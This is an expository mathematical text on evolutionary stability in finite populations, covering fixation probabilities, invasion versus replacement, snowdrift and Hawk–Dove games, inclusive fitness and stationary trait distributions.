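John Maynard Smith and George Price defined an evolutionarily stable strategy in 1973. Strategy B is stable against A if B players earn more than A players against a B player (P > S). If the two earn the same, B players must earn more against an A player (T > R). This is enough in an infinite population, where rare mutants die out before they affect anyone else's payoff. For finite populations, Nowak and colleagues require selection to oppose both invasion and replacement, and they call a strategy that meets both conditions an ESS_N. With small payoffs, B is an ESS_N against A if

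(N − 1)S < T + (N − 2)P and αN < β,

where α and β are the combinations of payoffs in their formula for ρ. In a population of two, both conditions reduce to S < T. In a large population, they become S < P and x* > 1/3, where x* is the frequency of A at which both strategies earn the same.

A strategy that is stable under the classical definition can fail to be an ESS_N, and an ESS_N can be unstable under the classical definition. Nowak and colleagues describe a game in which A and B are both stable in an infinite population, but only B is an ESS_N in populations of up to 12. Both are from 13 to 52, and only A is from 53 upwards. In a second game, playing B earns more than playing A against either type of partner, yet only A is an ESS_N in populations of up to 17. When an A player meets a B player in this game, the A player earns more, which matters most in a small population.

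A strategy that resists invasion can be very vulnerable to replacement. Suppose A players earn an enormous payoff R against each other and B players earn nothing against them. If P > S, a lone A player is at a disadvantage, but a second one almost guarantees that A takes over. With small ω, the lone A player reaches two copies before dying out about half the time, so ρ is close to 1/2 even in a very large population. This requires R to grow with N and outweigh the small ω. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* notes that simulations had not yet produced such replacements, because selection in them was usually strong.

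Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin proposed in 2013 to drop the condition on initial spread and require only that selection oppose replacement, a property they called evolutionary robustness. They argued that which strategy fixes matters more than how the invasion begins. In 2017, Molina and Earn asked when selection opposes replacement regardless of the details of reproduction. They considered every process without mutation in which the fitter type increases on average and one type eventually takes over. Selection opposes a mutant's fixation in all of these processes only if the mutant is no fitter than the residents at any frequency and less fit at some frequency. These conditions are also sufficient if the mutant can reach that frequency.

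The mutant must never be fitter because, if it has an advantage at even one frequency, Molina and Earn can construct a process in which that advantage has a strong effect and any disadvantage a weak one. The mutant then fixes at least as often as a neutral one. A conclusion about replacement that holds for every process therefore requires comparing fitness at every frequency.

### Growth while rare in a changing environment

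When conditions vary from year to year, biologists often judge a mutant by its long-run growth while rare, which is the geometric mean of its yearly growth factors. If good and bad years are equally common, a type that multiplies by 1.45 in good years and by 0.65 in bad years grows by 5% in the average year. But one good year and one bad year together multiply its numbers by about 0.94, so it shrinks in the long run.

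Proulx and Day (2001), in *What can Invasion Analyses Tell us about Evolution under Stochasticity*, argue that this measure can mislead in a finite population. It treats the mutant's frequency as nearly zero, but a single mutant already has frequency 1/N. If a mutant does badly below a frequency of 1% and well above it, a lone mutant among 50 individuals starts at 2% and so does well from the start. The measure also assumes that the mutant stays rare long enough to experience a representative series of years, but a run of good years can make it common, or even fix it, before the bad years arrive.

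They tested this on the lottery model, which suits plants and marine animals that each hold one of a fixed number of sites. Every year the adults produce young, some adults die, and the young compete at random for the empty sites. Strategies that produce more young have lower survival, and each year a random factor with a mean of 1 multiplies everyone's survival. Kisdi and Meszéna had used the geometric mean to analyse this model in 1995. They found that only strategy A could resist invasion by every other strategy in a constant environment, but that both A and B could in a fluctuating one.

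Proulx and Day instead calculated the expected change in the mutant's frequency. The random factor enters this calculation only through its mean. If n is an individual's number of young per year and s its average yearly survival, mutants increase on average when

n/(1 − s) is larger for mutants than for residents.

This quantity is the number of young that an individual produces over its expected lifetime. Neither the mutant's frequency nor N affects whether the mutant or the resident has the larger value. A mutant with the larger value therefore gains on average at every frequency, so its fixation probability is above 1/N. Fluctuations do not change which strategies pass this test, and if A has the larger value, it still replaces B more often than B replaces A.

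The two measures can give opposite results for the same mutant. Suppose annual plants die every year, while perennials produce 55% as many young each year and survive with probability 0.9 in good years and 0.1 in bad ones. Rare perennials among annuals then multiply by 0.55 + 0.9 = 1.45 in good years and by 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.65 in bad ones, the figures used above. Rare annuals among perennials multiply by 0.18 in good years and 1.64 in bad ones. Both geometric means are below 1, so neither type can invade the other. But a perennial produces 0.55/0.5 = 1.1 times as many young over its lifetime as an annual. In a population of any size, a single perennial among annuals therefore fixes more often than a neutral mutant, and a single annual among perennials fixes less often.

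Proulx and Day also simulated 30 strategies, any of which could mutate into any other. In populations of 1,000 that started with B, strategies close to B were still common after 1,000 generations. By generation 10,000, most individuals played A, whatever the starting strategy. In populations of 10,000, the starting strategy still made a difference after 10,000 generations. Moving from B to A takes longer as N grows, so in very large populations the geometric mean predicts what one would observe over any realistic period.

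Ecologists disagree about a similar measure, a species' growth rate when rare. Pande and colleagues argued in 2020 that only the sign of this rate is informative about the species' persistence, because the average time to extinction can fall as the rate rises. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) accepts that the sign matters more, but adds that the size of the rate matters for whether a particular group of invaders will establish itself.

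### Snowdrift games with small mutations

In the examples so far, mutants and residents differ greatly. Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, found that the two tests can disagree even for arbitrarily small mutations. They studied the snowdrift game, named after drivers who must clear a blocked road. Groups of n individuals form at random from a population of N. An individual that contributes x, in a group whose total contribution is τ, receives

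G(τ) − C(x),

where G is the benefit to every group member and C is the contributor's own cost. Fitness is the average payoff over many games.

Let residents contribute z and mutants z + δ. To first order, a mutant's payoff exceeds a resident's by

δ[qG′(nz) − C′(z)], with q = (N − n)/(N − 1).

The factor q is the probability that a given competitor is outside the contributor's group and so does not share the benefit. At a singular point the bracket is zero, and the payoff difference is of order δ². With i mutants it is ½κ(i)δ², where

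κ(i) = qG″ − C″ + 2q(i − 1)(n − 1)G″/(N − 2).

G″ and C″ are the second derivatives of G and C at the singular point. If G″ is positive, each additional unit in the common pool adds more benefit than the last. Contributing more then increases the benefit by more when others also contribute more, and contributing less reduces it by less when others also contribute less. Mutants of either kind therefore do better as they become more common.

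Molina and Earn's proposition states that selection opposes invasion but favours replacement, for all mutants close enough to a singular resident, if

0 < G″ < C″/q < [1 + 2(n − 1)/N]G″.

It applies to what they call symmetric birth–death processes, in which the number of mutants changes by at most one at a time and the odds that it rises rather than falls depend smoothly on the fitness difference alone.

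Molina and Earn prove it from the exact Moran formula, in which 1/ρ is the sum 1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + …. For small δ, γ(i) is about 1 − ½φκ(i)δ², where the positive constant φ depends on the process. The proof then has three steps:

1. The condition G″ < C″/q makes κ(1) negative, so a lone mutant is less fit than the residents.
2. The upper limit on C″/q makes κ(2) positive. Since κ(i) rises with i, mutants are fitter than residents whenever there are two or more of them.
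3. Replacing every later κ(i) by κ(2), the smallest of them, can only make 1/ρ look larger than it is. The sum is then about N − ½φδ²(N − 1)[κ(1) + (N − 2)κ(2)/2]. The upper limit on C″/q also makes the square bracket positive, so 1/ρ is below N and ρ is above 1/N.

In Molina and Earn's worked example, groups of five form in a population of 200, with G(τ) = τ² and C(x) = 2x + 1.0093x². The singular contribution is 0.2571. In an infinite population, the corresponding value is 0.2506, which is evolutionarily stable. They simulated ten million invasions for each mutant value, and the results agreed with the proposition. The exact formula gives a fixation probability of about 0.00513 for a mutant that contributes 0.01 more or less than the residents, compared with 0.005 for a neutral one. A lone mutant earns only about 0.000003 less than the residents, but when the population contains 67 mutants,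 each earns about 0.00026 more.

The range of C″/q in the proposition narrows as N grows because of the approximation in the third step. The weights N − i, under which the average number of mutants is (N + 1)/3, give a higher upper limit of [1 + 2(n − 1)/3]G″, which does not depend on N. For groups of five in a large population, selection opposes invasion and favours replacement if C″ is between 1 and about 3.67 times G″, provided that δ is small enough for the population size.

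A further result of Molina and Earn concerns a fixed game in ever larger populations, under any process in which the fitter type increases on average. Selection opposes both invasion and replacement in all such processes if C″ > (2n − 1)G″. If C″ is between G″ and (2n − 1)G″, some processes favour replacement and others oppose it, however large N is. Combined with the weights above, this gives for groups of five and positive G″:

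| C″/G″ | a lone mutant is | selection on replacement |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | fitter | favours it in every process |
| 1 to 3.67 | less fit | favours it in symmetric birth–death processes, opposes it in some others |
| 3.67 to 9 | less fit | opposes it in symmetric birth–death processes, favours it in some others |
| above 9 | less fit | opposes it in every process |

If benefits level off and costs accelerate as contributions grow, G″ is negative and C″ is positive. Selection then opposes replacement in every process once the population is large enough. Shared goods are usually assumed to have benefits and costs of this shape, and for such games Molina and Earn's result supports using infinite-population models.

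### When the two tests must agree

Theorists who use the selection gradient reply that these conflicts arise outside the conditions their results cover. Wakano and Lehmann name three ways to judge a mutant: its fitness while rare, its fixation probability, and its average long-run frequency when mutations between the two types are very rare. All three agree to first order in δ. So if S(z) is not zero and δ is small enough, a mutant that passes the invasion test also passes the replacement test.

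For unstructured populations, Molina and Earn's 2017 result extends this reply to processes in which ρ has no slope at neutrality. Invasion and replacement can then conflict only if the residents are at a singular point or the mutant differs from them more than slightly.

The coordination game is consistent with this reply, because its mutant always chooses A and residents never do. But the reply does not help with strategies that arise in a single large step, for which the two tests can still give different results.

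In the lottery model too, arithmetic and geometric mean growth favour the same mutants when mutations are small. Take a mutant that lies one hundredth of the way from the annual to the perennial, with 99.55% as many young as an annual and an average survival of 0.5%. While rare, it multiplies by 1.0045 in good years and 0.9965 in bad ones. Its arithmetic mean growth is 1.00050 and its geometric mean growth is 1.00049, so both measures favour it. Fluctuations affect the geometric mean only at order δ², and in this example the two measures disagree only if the mutant covers more than about 63% of the distance. Proulx and Day let mutations jump between any two strategies for this reason, since small steps would have led to the same local equilibria with or without fluctuations.

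The snowdrift result is harder to dismiss because its mutants can be arbitrarily similar to the residents. The residents must be at a singular point, as the reply requires, but Molina and Earn stress that smooth payoff functions and sensible processes produce such cases. In symmetric birth–death processes, however, small mutations move the population away from these points, because the gradient changes there at the rate nqG″ − C″, which is positive throughout the range where selection opposes invasion and favours replacement. In the example, residents who contribute slightly more than 0.2571 evolve towards larger contributions, and those who contribute slightly less evolve towards zero.

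The tests can disagree about somewhat larger mutations even when the residents are only near the singular point. If the residents contribute 0.001 more than the singular value, S(z) is positive, which predicts that selection opposes mutants who contribute less. A lone mutant that contributes 0.01 less is less fit than the residents, but its fixation probability is about 0.0051, above the neutral 0.005. The gradient correctly predicts whether selection favors fixation only for reductions of up to about 0.003.

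Infinite-population models can fail even when the two tests agree. In a 2019 preprint of *Effects of group size and population size on the evolutionary stability of cooperation* (2024), Molina and Earn found that many snowdrift games have a stable positive contribution in an infinite population but none in a finite one, however large. This happens when each group makes up more than a critical share of the population. The factor q explains why. Suppose that at zero contribution the marginal benefit is 1.25 times the marginal cost, and that benefits level off while costs accelerate. Selection then favours contributing only if q is above 0.8. With groups of five, this requires more than 21 individuals. If each group always contains a quarter of the population, q is close to 0.75 in large populations, so selection does not favour contributing in them. A gradient calculated for the finite population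 already includes q, so it gives the correct answer.

The reply is weakest at singular points that attract the population, because small mutations lead residents there, where S(z) is zero. Wakano and Lehmann study such a case, in which pairs of individuals invest in a shared good. With their parameters and N = 1,000, mutants that invest slightly more or slightly less than the singular value are fitter than the residents until they make up about 7% of the population, and less fit beyond that. Selection therefore favours their invasion but opposes their fixation, however small the mutation.

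## Which comparison shows that a mutant is favoured

A type that fixes does not necessarily last. Once type A has taken over from type B, new B mutants can arise and take over in turn. A may therefore be the more common type in the long run even if it seldom fixes, provided that B fixes still less often. Let ρ_A be the fixation probability of a single A individual among B residents, and ρ_B that of a single B individual among A residents. Theorists use three tests of whether selection favours A:

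- ρ_A is above its neutral value, which is 1/N in an unstructured population.
- ρ_A is above ρ_B, so that a single A replaces B more often than a single B replaces A.
- Mutation keeps producing both types, and the long-run average frequency of A is above the level that mutation alone would give.

### From fixation probabilities to long-run frequency

The comparison of ρ_A with ρ_B determines the long-run frequency if mutation is rare. Nearly all the time, the population then consists entirely of A or entirely of B. Suppose that mutation is symmetric, so that A mutants arise in a B population as often as B mutants arise in an A population. The population changes from B to A at a rate proportional to ρ_A, and from A to B at a rate proportional to ρ_B. Over a long period, the numbers of changes in the two directions can differ by at most one, so

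(share of time as B) × ρ_A = (share of time as A) × ρ_B.

The two shares add up to one, which gives

share of time as A = ρ_A/(ρ_A + ρ_B).

This is above one half exactly when ρ_A is above ρ_B. The argument does not require selection to be weak.

*A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* extends the result to biased mutation. If a mutation produces A with probability ν and B otherwise, and all-A and all-B populations have b_A and b_B births per time step, then the population spends time as all A and as all B in the ratio νb_Bρ_A : (1 − ν)b_Aρ_B. Birth rates matter because a mutation can occur at every birth.

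Setting ρ_A equal to ρ_B gives the frequency of A that mutation alone would produce. With equal birth rates and ν = 0.1, it is 10%. If ν is 1/2 but A individuals live half as long as B individuals, an all-A population has twice as many births as an all-B population. B mutants then arise twice as often as A mutants, and mutation alone would give A a frequency of one third, so an average frequency of 40% would mean that selection favours A. For any ν and any strength of selection, the average frequency of A is above the level produced by mutation alone exactly when ρ_A > ρ_B, so biased mutation does not change which type selection favours.

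### Taylor, Day and Wild's equivalence

Taylor, Day and Wild connect the two comparisons to the inclusive fitness effect, which weights an act's effects by relatedness. Their Proposition 4.1 covers a haploid Moran population of constant size in which every individual has the same surroundings, such as groups of equal size with symmetric dispersal. A differs from B by a small deviation δ, and the effects of different individuals on fitness add up. Each newborn mutates with probability u. A mutated newborn is A with probability p and B otherwise, whatever its parent was, so without selection the average frequency of A is p. For small enough δ, and in the limit as u approaches zero, three conditions are equivalent:

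1. ρ_A is greater than ρ_B.
2. The average frequency of A is greater than p.
3. The inclusive fitness effect of A is positive.

The proof starts from the long-run average frequency of A. This average is constant, so the effects of selection and mutation on it must cancel. Selection raises the frequency at an average rate equal to δ times the inclusive fitness effect times the average variance in type within the population. Mutation lowers it in proportion to u times the amount by which the average frequency exceeds p. When u is small, both types are present for a share of the time proportional to u, so the variance is also proportional to u. The mutation rate then cancels, leaving

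δ × (inclusive fitness effect) = K × (average frequency of A − p),

where K is positive. This makes the second and third conditions equivalent, and the time-share argument makes the first and second equivalent. Taylor, Day and Wild remark that a direct link between fixation probability and the inclusive fitness effect is hard to obtain, so their proof goes through average frequency.

The proposition compares ρ_A with ρ_B, but under small-trait weak selection, comparing ρ_A with 1/N gives the same answer. If B individuals express z and A individuals z + δ, then ρ_A ≈ 1/N + δρ′(0). A mutant B among A residents has deviation −δ, and the slope at z + δ differs from the slope at z only by order δ. So ρ_B ≈ 1/N − δρ′(0), and if one probability is above 1/N, the other is below it.

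### Both types less likely to fix than a neutral mutant

With small payoffs and distinct strategies, both fixation probabilities can be below 1/N. Let R = 1.5, P = 1 and S = T = 0. Players then earn something only if they choose the same strategy, and they earn slightly more if both choose A. With N = 100 and ω = 0.001, the formula of Nowak and colleagues gives ρ_A ≈ 0.00992 and, with the strategies exchanged, ρ_B ≈ 0.00967. Both are below 1/N = 0.01 because any mutant does badly while most of its partners play the other strategy. But ρ_A/(ρ_A + ρ_B) is 0.506, so if mutation is rare and symmetric, the population plays A about 50.6% of the time.

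The two comparisons give different weights to the stages of a takeover. In ρ_A, the payoff advantage Δ(i) of A players when there are i of them has weight N − i. For a B mutant, the same mixture contains N − i B players, so its weight in ρ_B is i, and the advantage is −Δ(i). Subtracting one from the other gives

ρ_A − ρ_B ≈ (ω/N) × [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(N − 1)].

Every mixture now has the same weight, whereas ρ_A on its own depends mostly on mixtures in which A is rare. In a large population, A therefore replaces B more often than the reverse if A players earn more than B players when the two are equally common. In a coordination game, this means that x*, the frequency of A at which the strategies earn the same, is below 1/2, instead of below 1/3 as in the one-third rule. The example has x* = 0.4. All the possibilities for coordination games in a large population with small payoffs are:

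| x* | ρ_A | ρ_B | more common in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | above 1/N | below 1/N | A |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | below 1/N | below 1/N | A |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | below 1/N | below 1/N | B |
| above 2/3 | below 1/N | above 1/N | B |

A larger ω makes the conflict much sharper. In the exact Moran formula, ρ_B equals ρ_A times γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(N − 1). With ω = 0.1 in the same game, ρ_A is about 0.0026, roughly a quarter of the neutral value, but ρ_B is only about 0.0002, so the population plays A about 92% of the time.

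Both probabilities can also be above 1/N. Suppose players earn a payoff only when they choose different strategies, with S = 1.5 for the A player and T = 1 for the B player. With N = 100 and ω = 0.001, ρ_A is about 0.0103 and ρ_B about 0.0101, because each type does well while it is rare.

The same conflict arises in games played in larger groups. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues, 2026) analyses public goods games in which a contribution costs c. Suppose that groups of three form in a large, well-mixed population, that the first contribution adds b to the benefit that members share equally, and that each further contribution adds twice as much as the one before. The paper's conditions then give ρ > 1/N for contributors when b/c is above 1.64, but contributors replace non-contributors more often than the reverse when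 b/c is above 1.29. At b/c = 1.5, a contributor is less likely to fix than a neutral mutant, yet the population spends more than half its time with everyone contributing.

Which comparison to use depends on the question. If a new strategy appears only once, its prospects depend only on ρ_A. If both types keep arising by mutation, comparing ρ_A with ρ_B shows which one is more common.

### Where mutants arise

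Taylor, Day and Wild's equivalence assumes that all individuals have the same surroundings. Tarnita and Taylor (2014) drop this assumption in *Measures of Relative Fitness of Social Behaviors in Finite Structured Population Models*. They define ρ_A as an average over all sites, weighted by the chance that the first A mutant arises at each. If mutation is rare and the total number of births is the same in both pure populations, comparing ρ_A with ρ_B gives the same result as the test of long-run frequency, for any population structure and any strength of selection. The inclusive fitness effect can give a different result from these two tests.

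Their example is a star with a centre and two outer individuals, under birth–death updating. The centre plays a game with each outer individual, and an individual's payoff is the total from its games. Mutation occurs at birth, so a mutant arises wherever a newborn lands. An outer individual's offspring always replace the centre, while the centre's offspring replace either outer individual. At neutrality, a newborn therefore lands at the centre with probability 2/3 and at each outer site with probability 1/6. Because the centre dies so often, its reproductive value is only 1/5, compared with 2/5 for each outer individual. A neutral mutant fixes with probability

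(2/3) × (1/5) + (1/3) × (2/5) = 4/15,

or about 0.27, although 1/N is 0.33.

Suppose that individuals play the donation game and A is cooperation. Tarnita and Taylor find that the inclusive fitness effect is positive if −11b − 21c > 0, whereas ρ_A is above ρ_B if −3b − 5c > 0. Neither condition holds for costly help, but for costly harm the second can hold without the first. If A individuals lose c to reduce each partner's payoff by h, b is −h. The inclusive fitness effect is then positive if h is above 1.91c, but ρ_A exceeds ρ_B if h is above 1.67c. With h = 1.8c, the population consists of harmful individuals more than half the time, even though their inclusive fitness effect is negative.

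The difference comes from the populations with only one type. When everyone is harmful, the central individual is harmed in two games and each outer individual in only one, so the central individual reproduces less often than it would in a peaceful population. Newborns therefore land more often at the centre, where reproductive value is low, so peaceful mutants tend to start in a worse position than harmful mutants do in a peaceful population. The inclusive fitness effect omits this because it measures how selection changes the composition of a population that already contains both types.

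Such an effect survives even when mutation is extremely rare, because a finite population then contains both types only for a share of time proportional to the mutation rate, so the total effect of selection between them is just as small. In an infinite population both types can persist, and selection outweighs rare mutation. Tarnita and Taylor leave open whether rare migration between unequal groups could have a similar effect in an infinite population.

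*A mathematical formalism for natural selection* gives the general form of the missing term. Besides the average change that selection causes in the weighted frequency of A, one must compare the average reproductive value of newborns in the two pure populations. If selection raises this value in an all-B population, A mutants start in better places, which helps A. The term is zero if selection does not alter who replaces whom in a pure population. This holds on the star if payoffs are averaged instead of summed, because everyone in a pure population then earns the same. The term is also zero under death–birth updating, because a newborn is then equally likely to land at any site.

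### When some classes mutate more than others

The place where mutants arise matters even if selection does not shift it. For the star, one can repeat the calculation for harmful acts with different assumptions:

| where mutants arise | neutral fixation probability | ρ_A > ρ_B if h is above |
|---|---|---|
| each site equally often | 1/3 | 2.40c |
| centre 2/3, each outer site 1/6, whatever the payoffs | 4/15 | 1.91c |
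| wherever newborns land, as payoffs determine | 4/15 | 1.67c |

The second row gives the same condition as the inclusive fitness effect. The first and second rows differ only in how often the sites mutate, and the threshold for the same act falls from 2.40c to 1.91c. A gradient for a population whose classes mutate at different rates must therefore include those rates.

McAvoy and Allen split the slope of the fixation probability into two parts. The first is the change that selection causes in the average reproductive value of the sites where mutants arise, which is zero if the mutation rate at each site is fixed. The second is the mutant's gains, summed over the course of the neutral process starting from those sites. Coalescence times are enough to calculate this sum only if mutants arise equally often at every site. Otherwise, each step before two lines of descent meet is weighted by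 the chance of mutation at the two sites the lines occupy at that step.

Unequal mutation can also make the test against the neutral value disagree with the other comparisons in a game without synergy. If newborns determine where mutants arise on the star, ρ_A exceeds the neutral value of 4/15 only if h exceeds 2.48c. At h = 2c, ρ_A and ρ_B are both below 4/15, but ρ_A is larger than ρ_B.

A further difficulty appears if A and B mutants tend to arise in different classes. On the star of ten individuals under death–birth updating, a neutral mutant is nine times as likely to fix from the centre as from an outer site. If A mutants arise only at the centre and B mutants only at outer sites, the population consists of A 90% of the time without selection. McAvoy and Allen therefore say that weak selection favours A if it raises the share of time the population consists of A above its neutral value.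 In this example, that requires ρ_A to be more than nine times ρ_B.

### Contagion without payoffs

So far, a mutant with no payoff advantage has always been neutral. Sheng and colleagues describe processes in which this is not the case. Each individual belongs to several groups, and a type held by n other members of a group has weight n^(1 + λθ) in that group, where θ is small and λ measures conformity. The individual adds up each type's weights over all its groups and adopts the type with a probability proportional to that total.

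With λ = 0, the individual in effect copies a random group member. With positive λ, two people who agree have more influence if they are in the same group than if they are in separate groups, which makes the rule conformist. With negative λ, they have less influence in the same group, so the rule favours novelty. On a network of pairs, n is always 0 or 1, so λ makes no difference.

For groups of three in a large population where everyone belongs to k groups, Sheng and colleagues obtain

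ρ ≈ 1/N − θλ × ln 2 × (2k − 3)/[6(2k − 1)].

With N = 100 and k = 5, a new type fixes with probability about 0.00991 under conformity (θλ = 0.001) and about 0.01009 under an equally strong preference for novelty (θλ = −0.001). The rule treats the two types alike, so ρ_A equals ρ_B in both cases, and with symmetric mutation each type fills the population half the time. Yet if we compared ρ_A with 1/N, we would conclude that selection opposes both types under conformity and favours both under a preference for novelty.

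Sheng and colleagues take θ = 0 as neutral, because the frequency of each type then stays constant on average, whatever the starting mixture. This gives a neutral fixation probability of 1/N. The argument from ancestry also gives 1/N, but it does not apply here because an individual responds to whole groups and has no single parent. When θ is positive, conformity puts a rare type at a disadvantage, even though neither type is better than the other.

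If payoffs matter too, the result depends on the benchmark. Sheng and colleagues add a game in which a cooperator pays c in each of its groups to give b to each other member. To first order, the effects of payoffs and contagion on ρ add up, and payoffs alone favour cooperators if b/c > k. For k = 5, c = 1 and λ = 1, their formulas imply that a cooperator's fixation probability exceeds 1/N only if b is above about 5.18. To fix more often than a type that spreads by the same contagion but has no payoff advantage, a cooperator needs only b > 5. Cooperators also fix more often than defectors if b > 5, because contagion lowers both fixation probabilities by the same amount. With b = 5.1, a cooperator's fixation probability is therefore below 1/N, even though payoffs raise it and it is higher than a defector's.

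## From a single replacement to long-term evolution

The fixation probability ρ is the chance that a mutant replaces the residents rather than disappearing. Traits such as aggressiveness or the sex ratio change through many such replacements, and each one alters the conditions for the next mutant. The selection gradient S(z) can still predict where a trait ends up if mutations are rare and change the trait by small steps.

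### One mutant at a time

If mutations are so rare that each mutant disappears or fixes before the next one arises, evolution consists of jumps from one trait value to another, called a trait substitution sequence. Wakano and Lehmann cite an upper limit on the mutation rate of about 1/(N ln N), which is 0.00014 for a population of 1,000.

Champagnat and Lambert (2007), in *Evolution of discrete populations and the canonical diffusion of adaptive dynamics*, derived the sequence from a model of individual births and deaths. They let the mutation rate approach zero and measured time in proportion to the wait between mutations, so periods with two types take up a vanishing share of the time. The rate of jumps from one trait value to another is the rate at which residents produce mutants, multiplied by the chance that a mutation has the required size and by the mutant's fixation probability. Even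 a harmful mutant can fix in a finite population, so the trait can move in either direction from any value, whereas only advantageous mutants replace the residents in the infinite populations of standard adaptive dynamics.

The gradient determines the average direction of these jumps. Suppose that each of the N individuals born per generation mutates with probability μ, that mutations raise and lower the trait equally often, and that their deviations δ have variance σ². A mutant fixes with probability 1/N + δS(z), so the trait changes per generation by an average of

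Nμ × average of δ[1/N + δS(z)] = Nμσ²S(z).

The term δ/N averages to zero because mutations are symmetric. Drift adds random changes with a variance of about μσ² per generation. A gradient too weak to matter over a short period can still dominate drift over a long one. With N = 1,000, μ = 0.001, σ = 0.003 and a constant gradient of 0.05, the trait rises by 0.00045 on average over 1,000 generations, while the random changes have a standard deviation of 0.003. Over a million generations, the average rise is 0.45 and the standard deviation is only 0.095.

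Champagnat and Lambert also took the limit of small mutations, speeding up time by the inverse square of the mutation step size. In this limit, the jumps merge into a continuous random motion that they call the canonical diffusion of adaptive dynamics. Its average part follows the slope of the fixation probability, and its random part comes from drift. In very large populations the random part becomes negligible, which leaves the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics, where the trait moves deterministically in the direction of the gradient.

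### Singular points and convergence stability

The factor Nμσ² is always positive, so the average change has the same sign as S(z). It is zero at a singular point, where S(z) = 0. A singular point attracts the population if S(z) is positive just below it and negative just above it, that is, if

dS/dz < 0.

This property is called convergence stability. The singular point in the insect colony example, where one sixth of the offspring become workers, is convergence stable, but the one in the snowdrift example is not. A trait can also stop at the end of its range, for example at z = 0 if S(0) is negative.

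According to Lehmann and Rousset, this prediction requires rare mutation, small deviations, symmetric mutations, equal mutation rates in all classes of individuals, and a population whose size and structure have settled before each mutant appears. Biased mutations would shift the resting point. If mutations tended to lower the trait, the average change would be zero where S(z) is slightly positive.

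Convergence requires a stronger condition when several traits evolve together, because one mutation can affect more than one of them. Let x and y be the distances of two traits from their singular values, and let their gradients be −x + 4y and −y. If mutations affect the two traits independently, both evolve to their singular values. But suppose that the mutational effects on the two traits have equal variance and are positively correlated. Selection favours a higher x when y is higher, and mutations that raise x tend to raise y too. If the correlation exceeds 0.5, the traits move away from the singular point. Lehmann and Rousset cite a condition by Olof Leimar that guarantees convergence whatever the correlations, and these gradients do not meet it.

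### How often a population has each trait value

Drift keeps moving a finite population away from its singular points. Lehmann therefore calculated the stationary distribution p(z), which gives the relative frequency of each trait value over a very long time. It follows from the time-share argument used above for two types. Take two nearby trait values, z and z + δ. The population changes from z to z + δ at a rate proportional to 1/N + δS(z), and back at a rate proportional to 1/N − δS(z). The ratio of the times it spends at the two values is therefore about

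1 + 2NδS(z).

Multiplying these ratios over many small steps gives

p(z) = K exp(2∫N S(y) dy),

where the integral runs from the lowest possible trait value to z, and the constant K makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula holds for a Wright–Fisher population without structure, where S(z) equals the slope of the fixation probability. For other life cycles, that slope takes the place of S(z).

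The peaks of p(z) inside the trait's range are the convergence-stable singular points, and its valleys are the singular points that repel the population. Near a peak, the trait's variance is about 1/(2N|dS/dz|), so a larger population or a steeper slope of S keeps the trait closer to the singular value.

Lehmann's derivation also covers populations with classes and fluctuating size. N then becomes the average number of gene copies, and S(z) includes relatedness and reproductive value. If the mutation rate or the variance of mutational steps depends on the trait, p(z) also contains the factor 1/(μσ²), because a population stays longer at trait values where mutations are rare or small. Lehmann obtains this generality by assuming that replacements are instantaneous. Champagnat and Lambert prove that replacements become instantaneous in the limit, but for a population without classes.

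The distribution may take a very long time to form. With μ = 0.001 and σ = 0.003, random changes alone need about 10⁸ generations to carry a trait from 0 to 1. If a population's environment changes sooner, p(z) is a better guide to where evolution is heading than to the traits one would observe.

### Hawk–Dove

In the Hawk–Dove game, two animals meet over a resource worth B. A Hawk takes it from a Dove, two Doves share it, and two Hawks fight, so that each receives (B − C)/2, where C is the cost of losing the fight. Let z be the chance of playing Hawk. The payoffs are then R = (B − C)/2, S = B, T = 0 and P = B/2. Lehmann prints the values of S and T the other way round, but the published result requires these. If fecundity is 1 plus the payoff, the gradient is

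S(z) = [NB − (N − 2)Cz] / [N(2 + B − Cz²)].

It is zero at

z* = BN/[C(N − 2)].

For B = 0.1 and C = 0.4, z* is 0.3125 when N = 10 and approaches 0.25 as N grows. Animals fight more in a small population because a Hawk that takes the resource from a Dove also reduces a competitor's fecundity, and harming one competitor matters more when there are few of them.

The gradient changes from positive to negative at z*, so z* is convergence stable. But in a population of ten, drift makes the peak of p(z) very flat. A population that always plays Dove is 86% as likely as one at the peak, and a population that always plays Hawk is 44% as likely. With N = 1,000, the trait has a standard deviation of only about 0.05 around z*, and a population at the peak is more than 100,000 times as likely as one that always plays Dove.

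Lehmann obtained a similar result for the sex ratio. Let z be the share of resources that a mother devotes to daughters, in a diploid population of N females and N males that mate at random. Daughters and sons together pass on equal shares of the gene pool, so the gradient is proportional to (1 − 2z)/[z(1 − z)] and is zero at 1/2. The distribution is

p(z) ∝ [z(1 − z)]^(N − 1),

whose mean is 1/2 for every N. Its standard deviation is 0.11 with ten females and 0.035 with 100. In species whose males are haploid, as in bees and wasps, the spread is slightly wider in small populations.

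### Coordination

A coordination game has more than one resting point. Let S = T = 0 and R > P > 0, so that partners earn something only if they choose the same action. Let fecundity again be 1 plus the payoff, and let z be the chance of choosing A. In an infinite population, small mutations then lead z to 1 if it starts above P/(R + P) and to 0 if it starts below.

In a finite population, drift can carry the trait across the valley between the two ends. The stationary distribution is

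p(z) ∝ [1 + Rz² + P(1 − z)²]^(N − 2).

With R = 0.3, P = 0.1 and N = 20, z = 1 is (1.3/1.1)¹⁸ ≈ 20 times as likely as z = 0. With N = 100, it is about 13 million times as likely. Over a long enough time, a finite population is therefore more likely to be near one end than the other, whatever its starting value.

A larger population also crosses the valley less often. The valley's lowest point, z = 0.25, is 66% as likely as z = 0 when N = 20, but only about one ten-billionth as likely when N = 1,000. A large population that starts near z = 0 may stay there longer than any realistic period, even though the formula assigns almost all the probability to z = 1. Champagnat and Lambert likewise note that their diffusion can visit several attracting points on very different timescales.

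The favoured end can be the one with the lower payoff. Suppose a player who chooses B still earns T = 0.25 when its partner chooses A, while the other payoffs are as before. Everyone earns three times as much from the game at z = 1 as at z = 0, but B has the higher expected payoff if the partner is equally likely to choose either action. Economists call B risk dominant and A payoff dominant. Lehmann's numerical analysis suggests that the distribution concentrates on the risk-dominant action. With these payoffs and N = 100, z = 0 is about 140 times as likely as z = 1 under the formula.

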